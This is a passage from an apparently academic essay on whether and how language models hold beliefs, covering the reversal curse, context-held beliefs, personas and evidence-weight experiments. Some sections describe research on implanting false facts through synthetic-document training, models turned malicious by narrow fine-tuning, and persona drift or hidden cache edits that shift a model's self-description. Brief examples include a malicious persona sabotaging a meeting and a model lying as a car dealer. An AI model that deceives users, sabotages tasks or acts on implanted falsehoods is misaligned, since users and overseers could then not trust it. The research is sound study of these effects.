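On Audi's distinction, the memorized product is a dispositional belief, as long as the model also uses it when a task calls for it. The model is only disposed to believe the product that takes written reasoning. The product computed within a pass is harder to classify. The weights don't specifically record that 17 × 23 = 391, so the model has to form the judgment, but it does this as quickly as it recalls a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which we implicitly believe whatever we can quickly derive from what we explicitly believe. On this view, the product might be an implicit belief, if we treat the model's method of multiplying as something the model believes.

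When a model answers "391" to 17 × 23, the reply looks the same whether the model remembered it, calculated it internally or worked it out in writing. A researcher can rule out written reasoning by making the model answer immediately. To separate memory from calculation, she could ask for many products of similar size. A model that relies on memory should do well on products that people often write down and badly on nearby ones that they rarely do, whereas a general method should work about equally well on both. The difference between memory and calculation may still be one of degree, since recalling that Paris is the capital of France also takes a series of computations through the network's layers.

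Audi's distinction also works slightly differently for models than for people. A person who works out 17 × 23 may remember the answer, and her disposition to believe then becomes a belief. A model's weights stay the same after it works out the answer, so in a new conversation it is still only disposed to believe it and has to do the multiplication again.

### How much computation to allow

We could try to save the dispositional standard by limiting the computation a model may use. Write $\theta$ for the model's weights and $c$ for the limit:

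$$B(\theta, c) = \{\,p : \text{the model reliably affirms } p \text{ when limited to } c\,\}$$

This covers only the affirming half of our definition, the half that causes the problem. Three possible limits would apply to the product as follows.

| Limit | Memorized | Computed in one pass | Reached in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval only | Believed | Not believed | Not believed |
| One forward pass | Believed | Believed | Not believed |
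| 1,000 tokens of reasoning | Believed | Believed | Believed |

Counting only retrieved answers as beliefs excludes too much. People believe that there are fewer than eleven planets even if they have never stored that sentence, and it would be strange to deny the same belief to a model that affirms it at once and relies on it. It also makes belief depend on how the model gets its answer, which a dispositionalist regards as irrelevant. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, borrow an analogy from Rohit Parikh in which some people who order a book care only that it ships quickly, not whether the seller had it in a warehouse or printed it on demand.

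One forward pass is a natural limit on how much computation a language model can use to produce an answer and still count as already believing it, because each pass through a given network has a fixed number of layers. But if a large network could multiply any two two-digit numbers in one pass, it would count as having thousands of beliefs about products nobody had asked for. We would say that a person who is very fast at mental arithmetic can work the products out, not that she already has beliefs about them. The limit also excludes some ordinary knowledge, since a model may need several passes just to write a long name, or may recall a fact only after writing half a sentence of background. Whether an answer falls within the limit also depends on how the question is worded. "Is 17 × 23 equal to 391?" needs a one-word answer and gives the model a number to check, while "Which two whole numbers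 above 1 multiply to 391?" requires a search.

A reasoning budget comes closer to how people use current models, but it counts conclusions the model has never drawn as beliefs. Suppose a model recommends a software library without examining its components, and could discover that the library is flawed only by writing 800 tokens about them. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, we would have to say that the model believed the library was flawed when it made the recommendation. That sounds like accusing the model of negligence or dishonesty, when it may only have failed to investigate.

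Our definition of dispositional belief avoids some of these mistakes because it also requires the model to act on the proposition. If the model looks into the components only when someone asks about them, it will keep installing the library and so won't count as believing that the library is flawed. This requirement doesn't help with the product of 17 and 23, though, because an agent ordering tiles for a floor 17 tiles wide and 23 long has a reason to multiply, and will both affirm the answer and act on it.

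Oddly, a model would gain many beliefs if a company raised its budget from 1,000 tokens to 10,000, even though this changes $c$ and not $\theta$. It might also lose some, since a model may affirm something when it has few tokens to work with and reject it when it has more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, changed its answer from "iron" to "cobalt" once it had written out the atomic numbers.

People also come to affirm new things without learning any new facts. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, imagines making a chess move that lets his opponent force checkmate in two moves. Someone could explain the mistake to him one step at a time, and he would already know each step, such as that the opponent's bishop can reach a certain square, but he had not accessed that knowledge when he chose the move. He notes that people can typically combine two or three relevant facts but not seven or eight. Like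 the step-by-step explanation, written reasoning can help a model because it lets the model combine two facts, write down the result, and use it in the next step.

### Information available for one purpose and not another

Elga and Rayo's proposal removes the need to choose a single limit. They begin with an example from the early 1980s, when hackers prized reverse phone books, which listed the same numbers as ordinary ones but sorted them by number instead of by name. A hacker could look up who had a certain number, then call that person and use their name to win their trust. An ordinary phone book contained the same information, but he would have had to search hundreds of pages for it.

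Human memory can be like this too. Jack rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she is the person in 23-H. If someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't come up with the name. Does Jack believe that the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden? If we say yes, we seem to predict that he can answer both questions, and if we say no, that he can answer neither.

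Elga and Rayo conclude that we have to say what information is available relative to each elicitation condition. They do this with an access table, in which each row pairs a condition with the information the person can immediately use under that condition. In Jack's table, the row for questions that give a name contains the apartment number, but the row for questions that give an apartment number contains nothing relevant.

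The conditions can be tasks as well as questions. Elga and Rayo describe a patient with brain damage who can use information about a slot's tilt to turn a card correctly when asked to put it in the slot, but not to say which way the slot is tilted or to hold the card at the same angle. Conversely, a model can name a library's flaw when asked but fail to take it into account when writing code.

Someone might object that Jack has no belief about 23-H until a question gives him one. Elga and Rayo compare this objection to Audi's view. They ask what fact about Jack before he is questioned explains why he answers one of the questions so easily. If there is no such fact, his memories are not part of his state of mind, which is hard to accept. If he has a memory that becomes a belief when he recalls it, we still need the access table to specify which questions make him recall it.

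For a language model, we can treat reasoning time as part of the elicitation condition. We might record in one row that the model can't give 17 × 23 when it has to answer immediately, and in another that it can with 1,000 tokens of reasoning. We then don't have to decide which row shows what the model "really" believes. We can say that the model is disposed to believe that 17 × 23 = 391, and state how much reasoning it needs.

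This goes slightly beyond the original proposal, which is about immediate access. But in a companion paper, *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Rayo and Elga describe a train of thought in which successive batches of obvious logical information become available as a person's attention shifts. A chain of thought could work similarly, with each written line making the next one obvious. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes their approach from one that explains limited access by how people process representations. The second approach seems to describe multiplication better, since the model's difficulty there is doing the calculation. Elga and Rayo's approach works well for Jack, who has already learned the name.

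Elga and Rayo suggest that we ascribe a belief that *p* to someone when the table predicts enough of the dispositions that ordinary people associate with that belief, a standard they take from Schwitzgebel. They reject the view that someone believes *p* if the information is available to them in at least one row. For models, that view would bring back the original problem, because one of the rows could allow unlimited reasoning. Elga and Rayo also warn against dividing the conditions too finely. A table with a separate row for every possible prompt would just list a model's responses without explaining any of them.

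### The reversal curse

Jack's one-way memory has a close counterpart in language models. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For some facts the name always came before the description, and for others always after. They included 30 paraphrases of each fact, all in the same order as the original, and then asked questions in both directions.

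| Order in training | Correct, same order | Correct, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly due to strict marking, since a description is harder to match exactly than a name. The zeros are more striking because, when the researchers gave the model a description it had only seen after a name, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the same data. Changing the training settings, using a larger dataset or switching to another family of models didn't help.

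GPT-4 easily concludes that B is A when the prompt contains "A is B", so the models weren't simply bad at logic. They can use the information in both directions when it is in the context, but only in one direction when they have to recall it from their weights.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave the researchers 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they asked about the same pairs in reverse, it named the child only 33% of the time. So the failures all involved facts that GPT-4 had produced in the other direction. For example, it could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. The researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data, so this evidence is less direct. They also worried that GPT-4's training might have made it reluctant to discuss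 private individuals, but models without such training showed the same gap.

This happens partly because models learn to predict each token only from the ones before it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that training on "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B from a context that contains A, but not predicting A from B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a stronger result for a simplified model, in which one block of a weight matrix has to store the links from A to B and a different block the links from B to A. Training on the forward facts fills in the first block and leaves the second at zero.

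To address this problem, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, keeping names and certain other phrases intact. This greatly improved the models' answers to reversed questions. The researchers also argued that more ordinary text, even trillions of tokens of it, wouldn't solve the problem because most facts appear rarely. An obscure composer's mother, for example, may be mentioned online only once, and so in only one order.

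The problem remained in 2026 for models with standard training. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on many facts in both directions, so that they could learn that the relations were reversible, and on some others in only one direction. Models that learned only by predicting the next token scored close to 0% on the reversals they hadn't seen. The researchers then hid parts of each fact during training and made the models restore them. Trained this way, Gemma 3 4B correctly answered 45.0% of the reversed questions about fictional celebrities and 16.7% of those about nonsense words. BERT-Large, an older kind of model that can use the words on both sides of a gap, scored 86.4% and 60.2%. When the researchers never hid A, so the models never had to predict it, all four scores fell to zero.

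Even the successful models don't seem to have learned a single fact usable in both directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the activations at the point where a model supplies the missing name, and found that those for "A is B" were far from those for its reverse. They also looked for a consistent step from a fact to its reverse, just as some networks use the same step to get from "man" to "king" and from "woman" to "queen". In Gemma, a probe couldn't distinguish the step between a fact and its reverse from the step between two unrelated facts. The researchers conclude that the models probably store the two directions separately. The models they tested were small, and a linear probe could miss a more complicated connection.

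This bears on an old dispute about how minds store beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which beliefs are more like maps than sentences. Someone with a floor plan that shows Beatrice Ogden in 23-H can use her name to find the apartment or the apartment to find her name. If these models stored facts this way, learning a fact in one direction should have let them answer in the other. They seem to store facts more like a phone book, which is easy to search only by name.

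A model that can't directly name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son may still find the answer by listing famous actors, recalling each one's mother, and stopping when the name matches. Once it has written "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the fact is in the context and the model can reverse it. Whether this works depends on how many tokens it may write and whether it lists the right actor. So the reversal curse may limit a model less if it can reason at length, even if its weights store the fact in only one direction.

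GPT-4 seems to have had an in-between belief that Mary Lee Pfeiffer was Tom Cruise's mother. An access table is more informative than that label because it shows which question the model would fail to answer.

### Stored in the weights but not believed

Models can also learn two facts and fail to combine them. In 2024, Mikita Balesni, Tomasz Korbak and Owain Evans taught models pairs of invented facts in separate documents, such as who a person's spouse was and where that spouse was born. The models could say where the person's spouse was born when they could write out the intermediate step, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. They could combine facts without writing out the step if one was invented and they had already learned the other in ordinary training.

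More recent work shows that models do combine familiar facts within a single pass, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it gave the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. So a model doesn't always need to write to draw a two-step conclusion. Whether it must write depends on the facts, and apparently on how the model learned them. An overseer who finds that a model knows both facts can't assume that it has drawn the conclusion.

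In the most extreme cases, a model stores a fact that no ordinary question brings out. In 2023, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people. When each biography appeared in only one form, a model could memorize the text but still be unable to answer simple questions about the person, even after being trained to answer the same kinds of question about other people. It could answer these questions if the original training data had included each biography in several wordings, or with its sentences in different orders. The variety seems to have led the model to attach the facts to the person's name instead of to the surrounding words of one text.

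This may be a belief that the model has trouble expressing. Rose and Schaffer discuss a student, Kate, who has memorized the date of Queen Elizabeth's death. When the teacher announces that one minute is left in the exam, Kate panics, her mind goes blank, and she writes "1603", feeling that it is only a guess. They argue that she still has the dispositional belief, because the date is in her memory, it guides her answer, and she will probably recall it once she calms down. Panic only masks the belief, as careful packaging can stop a fragile glass from breaking without making it less fragile.

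The memorized biographies differ from the case of panic because no change of circumstances, short of showing the model the original text, seems to help. To make the facts available for ordinary questions, the researchers had to train the model differently, which gave it different weights. That is more like making a new glass than unpacking an old one. A representationalist needn't count this as belief either, since the stored information isn't ready for use in reasoning and decisions.

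A model can also store a claim that it rejects. A model that has learned what flat-earthers say may easily produce the sentence "the Earth is flat", but it doesn't affirm the claim or plan journeys around it. Conversely, a model can believe that there are fewer than eleven planets without having stored that proposition, provided it reliably says so and acts accordingly. Storing a claim in the weights is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for dispositionally believing it, because dispositional belief depends on what the model can do with the claim and in which circumstances.

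## Beliefs held only within a conversation or a role

What a model can do depends partly on what somebody has told it. Suppose a user starts a chat by saying that the budget meeting has moved to Tuesday. For the rest of the chat, the model will say so if asked, put Tuesday in the reminder it drafts, and point out that the user can't also fly to Oslo that day. In every other chat, it has no information about when the meeting is.

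After the user mentions the meeting, the model might spend an hour on a spreadsheet, without the meeting affecting a single word, and still get the day right afterwards. The information therefore lasts beyond one forward pass, but it isn't in the weights, which are the same as before the user mentioned the meeting.

### How a conversation carries a belief

The keys and values from the user's message stay in the key-value cache. An hour later, when the model is about to write the day in the reminder, attention computes a third vector, called a query, from the current token and compares it with the stored keys. The keys from the sentence about the meeting match well, so their values get a large weight and bring "Tuesday" into the current pass. While the model was working on the spreadsheet, the same values were in the cache but got almost no weight.

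In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) call these links attention streams. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 of them, one for each combination of attention unit, layer and earlier token. The number alone doesn't show that the links carry anything like a belief, but they can carry things that the text doesn't contain. When Claude had to write a line to rhyme with one ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the new line began and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

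The cache doesn't have to survive. When a service moves a conversation to another server, it usually rebuilds the cache by running the model over the whole transcript again. With the same weights and text, the result is almost identical. So the user could close the chat on Friday, come back on Monday and find that the model still has the day right, even if only the transcript and the weights were kept over the weekend.

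To describe this, write $\theta$ for the weights and $h$ for the history of a conversation:

$$B_\theta(h) = \{\,p : \text{the model reliably affirms } p \text{ and acts on it in continuations of } h\,\}$$

A language model believes that Paris is the capital of France given almost any conversation history, but it believes that "the meeting is on Tuesday" only if somebody has said so in the conversation. Within that conversation, the belief about the meeting is an ordinary dispositional belief, inactive most of the time and available when needed. A memory feature that copied the meeting date into later prompts would extend the belief to the user's other chats, still without changing the model's weights.

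A trained model is disposed to believe what users tell it about their meetings, but it has a belief about a meeting only once a user has told it something. This is Audi's distinction between a disposition to believe and a dispositional belief. Someone might object that the user's message is just one more elicitation condition, and that the model has only a standing disposition to say "Tuesday" if told Tuesday. But the model would also say "Wednesday" if told Wednesday, and if such dispositions were beliefs, it would believe that the meeting was on all seven days.

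Nobody would raise the objection about a human colleague, because telling her about the meeting changes her brain. Telling the model changes only the transcript and the cache, so whether the message changed the believer depends on whether they are part of the believer.

### What has the belief

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, asks what sort of thing a user is talking to. He avoids the dispute over real belief by speaking of quasi-beliefs. A system quasi-believes *p* if we can interpret its behavior as that of something that believes *p*. Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment has them, in a passage that Congdon (2025) quotes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. He considers four main candidates for what has a chatbot's quasi-beliefs, and the answer about the meeting depends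 on which one we choose.

| Candidate | Difficulty | Does it believe the meeting is on Tuesday? |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | It doesn't change during a chat, and it behaves very differently in different chats | No |
| The hardware | One machine handles many chats at once, and one chat can pass through several machines | At most while it is handling this chat |
| The virtual instance: the model as it runs on this conversation, on whatever hardware | The service may switch to another model partway through | Yes, until the switch |
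| The thread: a series of instances, each of which takes over the conversation's history from the one before | It may span several models | Yes, throughout |

Chalmers prefers to identify the mind in a conversation with the thread. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance, because when a conversation switches models, the new model can't use the old model's cache and has to build its own from the transcript. If the switch happened in the middle of Claude's rhyme, the new model might plan to end the line with "habit" instead of "rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin think such a conversation contains two minds, one after the other.

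This disagreement hardly matters for the meeting, because the day is in the transcript and any competent model will recover it. The planned rhyme, however, was only in the cache, so the switch could destroy it. It therefore seems reasonable to attribute what is written in the transcript to the thread, and unwritten states to the virtual instance. Beckmann and Butlin allow that no single answer may be right for every purpose.

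The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all four candidates. He argues that successive forward passes share only a transcript and similar weights, which is too little to make them one lasting mind, so the character users seem to talk to is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the attention streams carry much more than the transcript. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, also argue against Birch and defend the idea that characters could have minds. But belief in the functional sense doesn't need the kind of lasting mind Birch has in view, because a transcript and a set of weights are enough to make the model write "Tuesday" every time.

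Congdon objects that a service could alternate between two models at every token. He hasn't tried this but expects the text would still make sense, and he concludes that threads exist, if at all, only at the level of single tokens. A dispositionalist could conclude the opposite. If the mixture of models still wrote "Tuesday" in the reminder, the disposition would have persisted through the switching, which is a reason to attribute it to the conversation as a whole.

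Congdon's other objection is harder to answer. If a user tells the model to play a villain, its quasi-beliefs can reverse at once. He thinks something that a single prompt can reverse is less a psychological state than a prediction about what fits the context.

### Characters and the model that plays them

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, start from the observation that a model trained on human text continues a conversation with whatever the character described so far would plausibly say. They call the model, together with the software that picks its tokens, a simulator. In their account, a character can appear to have beliefs if the simulator plays it convincingly, but the simulator has no beliefs of its own.

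Suppose a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup says that France are the champions. According to Shanahan and colleagues, the model is playing a truthful character who believes this, because a knowledgeable person in 2018 would have. In their view, the model itself doesn't literally believe it.

They also deny that the model commits to a single character. They compare it to a chatbot that plays 20 questions and has to think of an object. The chatbot gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, without ever choosing an object. If the player gives up, asks for the object, and regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well.

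Regenerating a reply is a useful test for beliefs held in a conversation. If the conversation already contained the belief that the object was a teapot, nearly every new version of the reply would say "teapot". The date of the meeting should pass this test, but the secret object fails it. (As Shanahan and colleagues point out, the chatbot could avoid the problem by recording its choice in a hidden note.)

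They use a similar test to distinguish kinds of false statement. A model that is making something up will give very different answers when the user regenerates the reply, whereas one with wrong information in its weights will keep giving the same answer. A model playing a liar may also be consistent within one conversation, but what it says will depend on its audience. For example, a model playing a dishonest car dealer would lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only its age.

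Suppose a model says that the Earth is round when it plays a geography teacher, and that the Earth is flat when it plays a guest on an invented podcast. If this happens in separate chats, Chalmers can say that two threads have opposite quasi-beliefs and neither contradicts itself. If it happens in one chat, a single thread seems to have changed its quasi-belief or to have inconsistent ones. Chalmers considers dividing threads by character, and says the results would be "less persistent than model instances but more psychologically unified". On Shanahan and colleagues' account, the teacher and the guest have different apparent beliefs, and the model has no view about the shape of the Earth.

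This last claim misses a difference between the two roles. If the user interrupts the podcast to ask for the shortest flight from London to Tokyo, the model will plan a route over a globe. It would also treat the Earth as round when playing the teacher, the guest's producer or no character in particular. The flat-Earth belief affects only what the model says as the guest. A dispositionalist can therefore attribute each belief to the widest thing whose dispositions fit it. The round-Earth belief would belong to the model, the belief about the meeting on Tuesday to the conversation, and the flat-Earth belief to the character.

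By this rule, the mistake about the World Cup belongs to the model, because an assistant, a sports reporter and a barman played by the same model would all name France. Shanahan and colleagues come close to accepting this when they describe such errors as incorrect information "encoded in its weights". They restrict their argument to models without further training by human feedback, which excludes nearly every commercial assistant, and say that such training may blur the line between the simulator and its characters.

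Shanahan's related papers are more open to attributing beliefs to whole systems than to bare models. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) denies that a bare model really knows anything, but allows that it makes sense to ask whether the system around it has beliefs. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) doubts that a simple chatbot has beliefs, partly because it can't walk over and check whether a pot is full of water. Less caution is needed as systems gain cameras, tools or robot bodies. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) adds that a longer lifetime and a lasting memory might narrow the gap between playing a character with desires and really having them.

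Some roles also change a model more than others. Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" only for a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that a model tends to settle into, such as the helpful assistant. They describe research by Sturgeon and colleagues, who found that models' internal representations of truth changed little when the models convincingly played historical figures. The representations changed more broadly in models that had become generally malicious after training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. Similarly, a helpful assistant playing Voldemort refuses harmful requests, but a model that has taken on the character more fully through training or prompting does not.

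Congdon is therefore right about some reversals but not all. When a model plays Charles Darwin, what it says in the role tells us little about its other dispositions. When its whole profile of dispositions changes, there may be nothing left that affirms the old belief, and it would be odd to say the model still holds it. The belief that the meeting is on Tuesday could survive even this change. Beckmann and Butlin point out that a new persona keeps access to everything in the conversation's cache, so a malicious persona that wanted to sabotage the meeting would still know the day.

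### The same answer with different evidence behind it

A belief that a model holds only within a conversation can be easy or hard to change. Suppose a user asks for a reminder about an event, and either pastes in the organizer's announcement that it is on Tuesday or just says, "I think it's Tuesday now." The model would put Tuesday in the reminder either way. If a colleague then wrote that she had Wednesday in her diary, we would expect the model to be less likely to keep Tuesday when the user had only said they thought it was Tuesday.

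Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this difference with coins. An ideal observer who begins with no idea how a coin is biased, and then sees $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, gives the next toss a probability of heads of

$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

One head in two tosses gives a probability of 0.5 for heads on the next toss, and so do 20 heads in 40. But after one more head, the first probability rises to 0.6 (3/5) and the second only to about 0.51 (22/43). Li and colleagues call the current prediction the content of a belief. Its weight is the number of new observations it is worth. We can call this evidence weight to avoid confusion with a network's weights.

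They tested nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Some prompts listed up to 64 tosses in order, and others only stated how many heads and tails there had been. Others reported the coin's bias or told the model to assume one. In some of the smaller models, the researchers also altered the activations. They then added the same new tosses in each case, usually sixteen of them with 25% or 75% heads, and fitted the model's new prediction to

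$$p_{\text{post}} = c + a\,\pi + S\,\kappa, \qquad w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

Here $\pi$ is the proportion of heads in the original evidence and $\kappa$ is the proportion in the $m$ new tosses. $a$ measures how much of the old belief remains, $S$ measures how far the new tosses move the prediction, and $w$ is the evidence weight. For the ideal observer, $a = n/(n+m+2)$ and $S = m/(n+m+2)$, so $w = n$. A list of 64 tosses and a summary of the same tosses should both give $w = 64$.

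The researchers asked for either the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses or the probability of heads on the next toss. The choice of question should make no difference. The table shows how much weight 64 tosses carried as evidence in five of the models.

| Model | List, next hundred | Summary, next hundred | List, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
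| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Across all nine models, the values ranged from 20 to 53 for lists and from 9 to 151 for summaries. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

The researchers also compared lists and summaries more directly, without relying on the formula. In the six models they ran themselves, they picked out lists and summaries that led to estimates within 0.02 of each other, then added the same sixteen tosses to each. In four models, the estimate then moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a list. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a list as after a summary. In Qwen3-32B, it moved about equally far in both cases.

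The content of the belief also depended on how the researchers measured it. When Llama 3.1 8B continued a list of 64 coin tosses, its probability of heads followed the list fairly well, with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would mean following it exactly. But its stated estimate for the next hundred tosses hardly followed the list, with a slope of 0.02. A reported bias in the coin affected the stated estimate but had almost no effect on the continuation.

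Li and colleagues propose that the models keep no running count of their evidence. Each time a model answers, it computes a new estimate from the text it attends to. To test this, they hid the first 48 tosses of a 64-toss list from everything that came after the list. Llama 3.1 8B had already processed the last 16 tosses with the first 48 visible, so any running count could have survived. But only about a third of the content and 29% of the evidence weight remained.

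Written reasoning largely removed the problem. When three of the Qwen models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and worked from the total, even if they had miscounted. They then treated the 64 tosses as worth 58 to 67, whether the tosses were given as a list or a summary. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave them a weight close to 64 in both forms, though Opus 5.5 has a reasoning step that users can't switch off. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a list.

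The researchers also used a steering vector, a direction added to a model's activations to change its behavior. They took the average difference between activations for lists with 75% heads and lists with 25%, and added it once at the end of a list. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, this produced the same prediction as a real list with more heads. However, the vector added the content of such a list without its evidence weight, so new tosses removed more of it. After sixteen new tosses, at most 12% of the added content remained in Llama and 24% in Qwen, compared with 42% and 43% for real lists. A neutral passage about a town library, as long as the new tosses, left the added content in place, so the loss was due to the new evidence and not just the extra text.

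This didn't happen in every model. In Qwen3.8-27B, a version of the vector added at sixteen positions kept 40% of its content, compared with 29% for a real list. This might be because most of that model's layers use a recurrent state instead of ordinary attention, or because the model is newer. The researchers couldn't tell which. They also tried to install evidence weight directly by adding the difference between lists of 64 tosses and lists of 8 to a short list. In Llama, the short list was then worth 3 to 5 tosses, compared with 17 for the long one.

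A model's current answer is therefore not enough to identify its dispositional belief, because the disposition also includes what the model would do after a contrary message, a long digression or a differently worded question. Two chats that agree about Tuesday now can disagree after one more email. To test for such differences, a researcher has to copy the conversation at a given point and continue the copies in different ways. The coin experiments cover only one artificial task, and beliefs about meetings may behave differently, but the method would also work for them, since a researcher could send the same doubtful email to both chats.

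### Beliefs that drift

None of Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards for a belief representation requires a belief to last. This seems right for representations, since a belief can be accurate, coherent and in use for just one afternoon. If the user writes that the meeting is now on Thursday, a model that still represented it as being on Tuesday would perform worse. A dispositional standard needs more stability, because a belief that disappeared whenever the subject changed would be little help in predicting the model's behavior. Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief* allow a belief to change, but normally only because of new evidence.

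Long conversations can change what a model says without giving it much evidence. Chalmers receives emails from people who think that a conscious being, whom he calls "Aura", has emerged from their chats. Beckmann and Butlin describe a similar case in an experiment by Lu and colleagues, who first had models play 275 characters. The models' activations varied mainly along an axis from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like ghost and demon. In a later conversation, the user gradually asked Qwen 3 32B to focus on its own experience. Its activations drifted away from the teacher and librarian end of the axis, and it began to say that it was conscious. When the researchers limited this drift, it stopped saying so. Whether or not the model is conscious, being asked to focus on its experience is weak evidence that it has any, so the change looks more like a failure of stability than like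 learning.

Beckmann and Butlin ran two small experiments to find out what maintains such a persona during a conversation. They first found that the persona was apparently inactive while the model read the user's messages, when the same direction in the activations seemed to represent the user instead. They then edited the cache of a finished Aura conversation without changing the transcript. They moved only the stored keys and values for the model's own earlier words, by about 15% along the direction that Lu and colleagues had found. When asked "Who are you?" ten times, the model always called itself a ghost in the machine with the original cache and a language model with the edited one. On twelve other questions, an automatic judge's average rating of how Aura-like the answers were fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9.

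These results are preliminary and come from one model, but they suggest that a conversation can hold a model's view of itself much as it holds the date of a meeting. The view had no visible effect while the model read a message, and the model retrieved it from the cache when it had to reply. Unlike the date, the changed view can't be found by reading the transcript, because the edit left the text as it was.

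A drifting persona may also change how the model represents other claims. Beckmann and Butlin report that Lampinen and colleagues found a persona-dependent direction that separates claims the model represents as true from those it represents as false. If so, a probe could correctly show that the model represents a claim as true at the start of a chat and as false two hours later, even though no one argued against it. To learn what a model believes late in a long conversation, researchers would have to test it at that point.

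## Experiments on whether affirmation, action and internal state agree

A model can say that a claim is true, act as if it were true and represent it as true, but it can also do some of these without the others. To find out whether all three agree, researchers have to run several tests on the same proposition.

In an early study, *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase and colleagues (2021) tested whether small models of about 100 million parameters gave the same answer to a claim and its paraphrase, such as "A viper is a vertebrate" and "Vipers are vertebrates". They also tested whether a model that accepted this claim accepted its consequences, such as that a viper has a brain. Then they edited the model's answer to one claim to see which other answers changed. The edit should change answers that depend on the claim and leave unrelated ones, such as the answer to "Chile is a country",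 as they were.

The models that Hase and colleagues tested were consistent across paraphrases less than 70% of the time, and the results on entailment were mixed. When the researchers drew a graph of which answers changed together, many of the links made no sense. They concluded that the models had the qualities of belief only to a limited extent. We can learn little about current models from ones this small, but the tests are still useful for measuring dispositions to affirm and infer. The tests can't establish whether a model would act on what it affirms, or what is active while it answers.

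### Twenty-four false facts

Testing for belief with true facts is hard, because a model that gives the right oven temperature for a cake may just be copying a typical recipe. If researchers implant a false fact and the model then uses it, they know where it came from. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time.

| Plausibility | Number | Example |
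|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | The uprising against Syria's Assad regime in December 2024 failed |
| Events before the training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

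For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs about a world in which it was true, with supporting evidence and consequences. They then tried three ways of getting it into the model:

1. Prompting. Claude wrote 20 system prompts, which are standing instructions at the start of a conversation, and the researchers kept the most convincing one. The weights stayed the same.
2. Direct editing. A method called AlphaEdit changed the weights of one layer so that a subject led to a new answer, such as 450°F instead of 350°F for baking cakes.
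3. Training on synthetic documents. The researchers generated 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that supported the false fact, mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and trained the model to predict the text.

"Believe It or Not: How Deeply Do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?" measures belief depth, which is how far an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. The experiments tested whether the model used the fact in other tasks, kept to it when challenged, and represented it internally the way it represents true statements.

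### Using a fact without being asked about it

In the first group of tests, the model did tasks related to the implanted fact without being asked about it. If the fact was that cakes bake at 450°F, the model might have to write code for a smart oven, recommend safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. A second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one.

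Prompting and document training both did well here, though less so on egregious facts in the practical tasks. Direct editing mostly failed. For example, one false fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. The prompted and document-trained models both used this when repairing a trading algorithm and mentioned it when advising a university on its finance courses. The directly edited model gave ordinary advice about the courses.

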